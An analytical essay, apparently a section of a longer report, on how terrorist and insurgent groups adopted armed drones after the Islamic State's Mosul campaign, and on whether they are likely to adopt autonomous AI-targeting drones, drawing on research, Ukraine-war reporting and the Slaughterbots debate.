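Attacks with many drones remained rare for years after Mosul. In Haugstvedt's data, 79 per cent of attacks involved one drone and 14 per cent involved two. He recorded two whenever a report said "drones" without giving a number, so some of those attacks were probably larger. The Houthis launched the two largest attacks, one with 17 drones against a Saudi military base in 2021 and one with 14 against ships in the Red Sea in 2023, and defenders reportedly shot down all of the drones.

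On 11 March 2026 the Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg separatist group in northern Mali, sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. A Russian air-defence system stopped most of the first wave but failed against the second. Lyammouri and Milnes call this a swarm, in the loose sense of a large coordinated launch. The attack resembles the worst days in Mosul more than the use of a new kind of weapon. However, the Tuareg group launched its drones together, while the Islamic State spread its 70 over a day.

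Rassler's example of a drone attack at sea came before his forecast. In January 2017, the Houthis reportedly hit a Saudi warship with an unmanned boat and killed two sailors.

### A burst and a plateau

In 2025 Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage proposed that these events fit a pattern from evolutionary biology called "punctuated equilibrium", in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. From the 1990s to 2014, they argue, armed groups experimented with drones and mostly failed. The Islamic State then caused a burst of change between 2014 and 2018. From 2018 to 2024 other groups adopted its methods without going far beyond them. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage expect the war in Ukraine to set off the next burst.

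Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 fits the plateau fairly well. Small commercial drones armed with explosives struck observation towers, cameras and communications along the Gaza border, which left Israeli forces partly blind while Hamas fighters broke through. As in Mosul, the drones were cheap, numerous and closely tied to a ground assault. But Hamas also launched 35 drones of its own design, built to fly into their targets, and it had been developing drones with Iranian help since before the Islamic State's first drone bombing.

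Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024, is harder to classify. Like the Islamic State, it started by dropping grenades from consumer drones. By its final offensive it had a specialised drone unit, workshops that printed parts, and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing goggles steers into the target. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage count these as advances but still place the group on the plateau.

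They treat the Houthis as the exception, because Iranian designs, parts and training gave the movement drones with ranges of well over 1,000 kilometres. The exception is very large, since Haugstvedt attributes 431 attacks to the Houthis, or 38 per cent of his total, and 257 to the Islamic State. The number of attacks did not level off either, as his busiest year is 2023, ahead of 2017. The plateau applies only to the methods of groups without a state sponsor, and the number of those groups using such methods still grew.

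Even at the low end of Rassler's estimate of monthly attacks at the peak, the Islamic State would have passed the open-source count of 257 attacks within five months. Either open sources missed many of its attacks, or his estimate is too high, or both.

### Copying, common products or state help

Similar attacks in different countries do not show that one group copied another. The groups may have bought the same drones and found the same fairly obvious use for them, or a government may have taught them.

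The Islamic State's own branches in West Africa were late to use armed drones, which suggests that learning from the Islamic State was not the main way the practice spread. JNIM, which belongs to the rival al-Qaeda network, was bombing from drones 15 months before the Islamic State branch ISWAP, and Islamic State Sahel Province's first confirmed use came only in January 2026. The branches may have lacked money or suppliers, and anyone could watch the Mosul films without joining the group. But the best-known film had been public for more than six years when JNIM began, and Hezbollah and Jund al-Aqsa, which had apparently bombed from drones in 2016, were also possible models.

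Cheap products explain the similarity of the attacks better than imitation does. Seldon's *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones* describes a study which found that terrorist groups without a state sponsor, like Mexican cartels, use commercial drones, rely on scattered suppliers and improvise modifications. Jihadists and drug traffickers have little reason to imitate each other, but they can buy from the same sellers. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) reports that NCITE's researchers also see the same models and tactics in unrelated conflicts and conclude that the market shapes what groups can do. One of the researchers added that cartels had used other armed groups and the war in Ukraine as case studies, so groups can buy the same products and also copy each other. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State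 armed groups*, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) attribute drone use by the many groups fighting Myanmar's military government to both commercial parts and networks that share knowledge.

Quadcopters were on sale throughout the six-year delay in Africa, so availability cannot explain it. The war in Ukraine fits the dates better. JNIM's first drone strike came 19 months after Russia's full-scale invasion, and Colombia's surge in drone attacks followed in 2024. This evidence is only circumstantial, and Mexican cartels had started using armed drones before the invasion.

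State help matters most for the largest users. Groups with ties to Iran carried out 53.9 per cent of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data, which run to the end of 2023. The Islamic State carried out another 257, leaving about 260 by all other groups worldwide. The data undercount attacks by smaller users, since Haugstvedt included only incidents whose date, place and target he could verify, and found just 22 in Mexico. Still, groups that might have copied the Islamic State without a sponsor's help carried out a minority of the recorded attacks.

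A group can rely on both a state sponsor and the commercial market for its drones. Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf*, a reprint of a 2020 article by the American researchers Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed, found that only three non-state groups had military-grade drones. These were Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all sponsored by Iran. Commercial drones had spread much more widely. The Century Foundation's *Beyond the Axis* describes how Iran trains and arms its allies and eventually teaches them to build attack drones from commercial components. Ukraine may have done something similar on a smaller scale. According to reports from late 2024, its intelligence service gave Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham about 150 FPV drones and sent about 20 experienced operators.

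The best attempt to separate these causes statistically is another study by Chávez and Swed, *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* (2024). They compared 998 armed groups active between 1995 and 2019 to see which characteristics went with having a drone programme. Ties to other armed groups were the strongest predictor. Iranian sponsorship was also significant, and groups that attacked more intensively or trafficked drugs were more likely to adopt drones.

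The finding about ties fits the idea that groups learn from one another, but allies also share suppliers, money and sponsors, which could also explain it. The finding concerns ties between groups in general, not ties to the Islamic State. The study also counts drones used for filming and scouting as well as for attacks, and its data end before most of the groups in West Africa and Colombia had armed their drones. A better test would need the date of each group's first armed flight and its contacts and suppliers at the time.

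Groups sometimes get help with drones from unexpected sources. ADF Magazine reports that the Islamic State's branch in Somalia is developing its drones with help from the Houthis.

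## What a piloted drone can show about autonomous weapons

People who cite the Islamic State's drones as a warning about autonomous weapons generally argue that armed groups will use such weapons before long. The Islamic State armed a consumer product within a few years of its going on sale, they reason, and the software that lets a weapon find its own targets is also becoming cheap.

The Islamic State's record supports only the opening claim, since Rassler knew of no autonomous drone among its aircraft. "Stack" is a better word for the piloted drones that one general likened to a swarm. In a stack, several drones fly at different heights over the same area. One watches, another confirms the target and a third strikes, while people pass information between the drones. In 2025, Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage wrote that they see evidence that the Islamic State flew its drones this way.

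In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues observed that piloted drones were already doing serious harm in some conflicts before anyone had added autonomy. They expected autonomy to increase the damage that one person or a small group could do, for example by launching many armed drones at once. They treated piloted drones as a starting point for the threat. That is a weaker claim than saying that a group able to arm a quadcopter can also build an autonomous weapon.

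### What came ready-made

The Phantom came with software that held it steady, so nobody in the Islamic State had to write any. If software for selecting targets were also sold ready-made, the comparison between autonomous weapons and the drones used in Mosul would be close.

Some parts of an autonomous weapon are already easy to get. The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke point out in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that anyone can download flight-control software for drones and programs that detect and track objects in aerial images. Developers wrote most of this software for research or for harmless uses such as search and rescue. A group would still have to combine the software with an aircraft and a munition and test the result until it worked.

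Broekaert and Clarke also cite the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are easy to obtain, fairly cheap, portable, easy to hide, simple to use and on sale to the public. A Phantom met all these conditions. An autonomous weapon assembled from free software is cheap and portable, but it is neither simple nor sold as a finished product. DJI perfected a drone that could hover because film-makers wanted one, but there is almost no civilian demand for a drone that decides whom to hit.

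### Twelve drones, twelve pilots

Autonomy might have reduced the number of pilots the group needed at one time. General Thomas said that 12 drones were overhead at one point, and with one pilot for each drone, that took 12 pilots. The group may not have needed more over the whole day, since 12 pilots flying six times each would account for 72 flights.

Machine-vision lock-on would barely have reduced that number. It steers a drone to a target that a person has already chosen, so it takes over only near the end of a flight. If it flew the last 30 seconds of a 15-minute flight, each pilot would do a thirtieth less flying, and 12 drones in the air together would still need 12 pilots. Software that lets one person supervise several drones would have reduced the number more. With a program developed by the Ukrainian company Swarmer, one operator can control up to seven drones, and at that ratio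 two people could have handled all 12. With fully autonomous drones, one person could in principle have launched them one after another and left.

The group would still have needed 12 aircraft, 12 munitions and a launch site within range of its targets. It might even have needed more aircraft than before, because a quadcopter that drops a grenade can fly back for another, while a drone that crashes into its target is destroyed. At 70 one-way attacks a day, the batch of 150 drones that Conflict Armament Research traced to Dubai would have lasted about two days.

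It is also unclear whether the group was short of pilots. A beginner could fly a Phantom, and most flights were probably for scouting, where someone had to watch the video anyway to correct mortar fire or guide a suicide driver. Software that selected targets would have replaced the pilot only on bombing missions. It would have been more useful later in 2017, after coalition aircraft had destroyed pilot schools and killed specialists, but the same air campaign also destroyed workshops and depots.

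Autonomy would have helped most against the jamming that stopped the flights over western Mosul. A pilot with lock-on could have chosen a target from outside the jammer's cone of coverage and let the drone finish the attack. A drone that found its own targets would have needed no radio link, although it would have needed another way to navigate if the jammer also blocked satellite signals. Either would probably have kept the attacks going longer. Iraqi soldiers could still have shot at these drones, as they did at the piloted ones, and the loss of territory would have ended the programme anyway.

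Telling friend from enemy would have been another problem. The Islamic State drove vehicles captured from the Iraqi army, so software trained to recognise army vehicles would also have recognised the group's own. The group could have avoided this by sending drones only where it had no fighters. It also had little reason to care about civilians. Brian Fishman, a terrorism analyst whom Broekaert and Clarke quote, argues that armed groups willing to accept imprecise targeting can use less sophisticated AI. A group like this one might therefore use weapons that a professional army would reject as too inaccurate.

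### AI targeting in Ukraine

Most of the automation that has become cheap is lock-on. By mid-2025 it added a few hundred dollars to the cost of an FPV drone, which was typically less than $500, according to David Hambling, a British journalist who specialises in military drones. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with FPV drones launched from trucks. Pilots controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone network, with AI targeting as a backup, which in some cases guided a drone the rest of the way to an aircraft. People planned the raid and decided what to attack, so it is better evidence of cheap guidance than of machines that choose their own targets.

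Some systems reportedly choose their own targets. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter, can recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and reportedly attacks without a human decision. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what was probably the first time that autonomous drones killed people. About two years before it was published, ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets within an area that people had selected. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. The strike was reportedly a one-time test.

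Castellanos-Jankiewicz also writes that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, in July 2026. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), apparently about the same attack, says the AI on a Russian drone picked its own target. Both are opinion pieces calling for new international rules, and a technical examination of the drone would be stronger evidence. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that autonomous killing is purely hypothetical.

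These attacks are a tiny part of the drone war. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. People flew the vast majority of drones in the war, according to the American defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn, who found no true swarms. Some observers expected swarms in 2025. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the ten drones near Bakhmut a swarm, but ten drones can hit the same field without coordinating.

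Some FPV drones in the war avoid jamming without AI. They trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to block. The cable adds $200 or more to the price, roughly as much as lock-on, and by 2025 both armies were using such drones in large numbers. An armed group that wanted to get past a jammer could therefore choose either lock-on or a cable, and the cable would leave the pilot in control throughout.

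### Whether a non-state group has used one

As of spring 2026, no non-state armed group was publicly known to have used an autonomous weapon. Broekaert and Clarke, whose research runs to April 2026, found no clear evidence that the Islamic State had carried out AI-enabled attacks or adopted fully autonomous drones. They found the group's supporters suggesting online that a chatbot could write the code for a drone attack. The supporters discussed the idea without sharing any code, though they may have shared some in more private channels.

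JNIM is a possible exception. Milnes and Lyammouri have suggested that it may already be using open-source AI to modify its drones, because its targeting has improved and it has got around geofencing. Broekaert and Clarke think this needs more evidence. The geofencing argument is particularly weak, since Rassler cites a report that the Islamic State was getting around DJI's no-fly zones in 2017, before such AI tools existed. JNIM's targeting could also have improved because its pilots became more skilled.

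Similar caution applies to reports from January 2025 that the Islamic State's branch in Somalia had acquired a significant number of Chinese commercial drones with some autonomous features. Many consumer drones now have such features to help with flying or filming, and owning one does not show that anyone has used it to select targets autonomously.

The answer also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreed definition. The Houthis have long-range attack drones of the Iranian Shahed type, which can follow a programmed route to fixed coordinates without a pilot, so Rassler's finding that the Islamic State had no pre-programmed drones does not hold for non-state groups in general. But a person chooses the coordinates before launch, and a basic Shahed cannot look for a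 different target on the way. If it still counts as autonomous, then non-state groups first got autonomous weapons years ago, from a state.

A real case could also have gone unnoticed. From the ground, a drone that finds its own target looks much like one with a skilled pilot. Proof would normally require the drone's software or the word of the people who launched it. News reports about the Bakhmut attack appeared in June 2026, about a year and a half after the attack, and relied on a manufacturer who was willing to talk. An armed group might boast about such an attack, but the claim would be hard to check.

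### The argument over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, four months after the battle for Mosul ended, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, released the short film *Slaughterbots*. In the film, unidentified attackers murder politicians and students with palm-sized drones that find people using facial recognition and kill them with small explosive charges.

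Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied in *IEEE Spectrum* that the film's scenario was far-fetched. He said it assumed that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them would work, that governments could not keep them from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise large coordinated attacks. Russell and three colleagues answered in the same magazine. They argued that because such weapons need no individual supervision, a few people can launch as many as they can obtain. They wanted a treaty to prevent mass production, since weapons that armies buy in quantity tend to reach other users.

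The Islamic State's drones offer some support to both sides. The group obtained mass-produced aircraft through ordinary trade and governments failed to stop it, much as Russell's side would predict. However, these were consumer camera drones, which governments had little reason to restrict, while Scharre was writing about military weapons. His confidence in defences also fits what happened in Mosul, where jammers worked quickly once they arrived. But those jammers worked by cutting the link between a drone and its pilot, and the drones in the film had no pilots.

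Events in Ukraine have weakened Scharre's objection about production. Ukraine alone planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. These are larger than the drones in the film, and people fly nearly all of them, but armies are now buying small, explosive-carrying drones by the million, and lock-on is cheap to add. His doubts about whether terrorists could organise a mass attack have held up better, because even drones that need no pilot must be obtained, armed, stored and moved without attracting the police.

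### Sudden or gradual change

Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage expect a new burst of drone terrorism, with more drones, higher speeds and longer ranges. Hambling warns that a single terrorist could in principle send out dozens of autonomous drones at once, and that plotters could hide drones near a target and leave the country before the attack. Hiding drones in this way would be a bigger change than anything in the Mosul example, because it would reduce the risk of arrest as well as the number of pilots.

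In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, predicts slower change that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It describes terrorist groups as mostly conservative, because a failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose the whole organisation. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks over the past decade. A group considering a complicated AI weapon has to compare it with methods that already work.

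This is a good reason to expect delay, but much of the CSIS paper is about propaganda, recruitment and planning. Its short passage on drones gives less reason to expect delay, because it accepts that terrorists could use off-the-shelf image-analysis software to identify targets without satellite navigation. CSIS also says that groups usually adopt technology once it is widely available or once governments and companies have proved that it works, and lock-on already meets that description in Ukraine.

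Broekaert and Clarke object to what they call a narrative of pandemonium, in which terrorists always master new technology quickly and the authorities always respond too slowly. They note that analysts have long discussed terrorists using self-driving cars to deliver explosives, but this has not yet happened. They expect some Islamic State branches to adapt open-source navigation software to keep commercial drones at least partly working under heavy jamming. They do not expect these branches to match Ukraine's AI-equipped drones, and think the branches may find simple one-way drones more efficient. But they add that even a crude AI-assisted attack could have great propaganda value, which might tempt a group to try one before it made military sense.

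These forecasts are more alike than they first appear. In the short term, Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage expect armed groups to fly stacks that depend heavily on human control, with autonomous swarms coming later if at all. They also think a group without territory, reliable suppliers or a state sponsor would struggle to sustain a large campaign and would be more likely to save up drones for one attack or a short series. A group could do this without autonomous weapons. The recent growth in attacks by groups in Africa, Latin America and Pakistan is consistent with this, since the known cases involve piloted drones.

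The remaining disagreement is about how long armed groups will take to adopt autonomy once armies have shown that it works. Past delays have varied widely. The Islamic State's West African branch carried out its first documented armed drone attack almost eight years after the best-known Mosul film. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, which reportedly had Ukrainian help, was using FPV drones less than three years after Russia's full-scale invasion.
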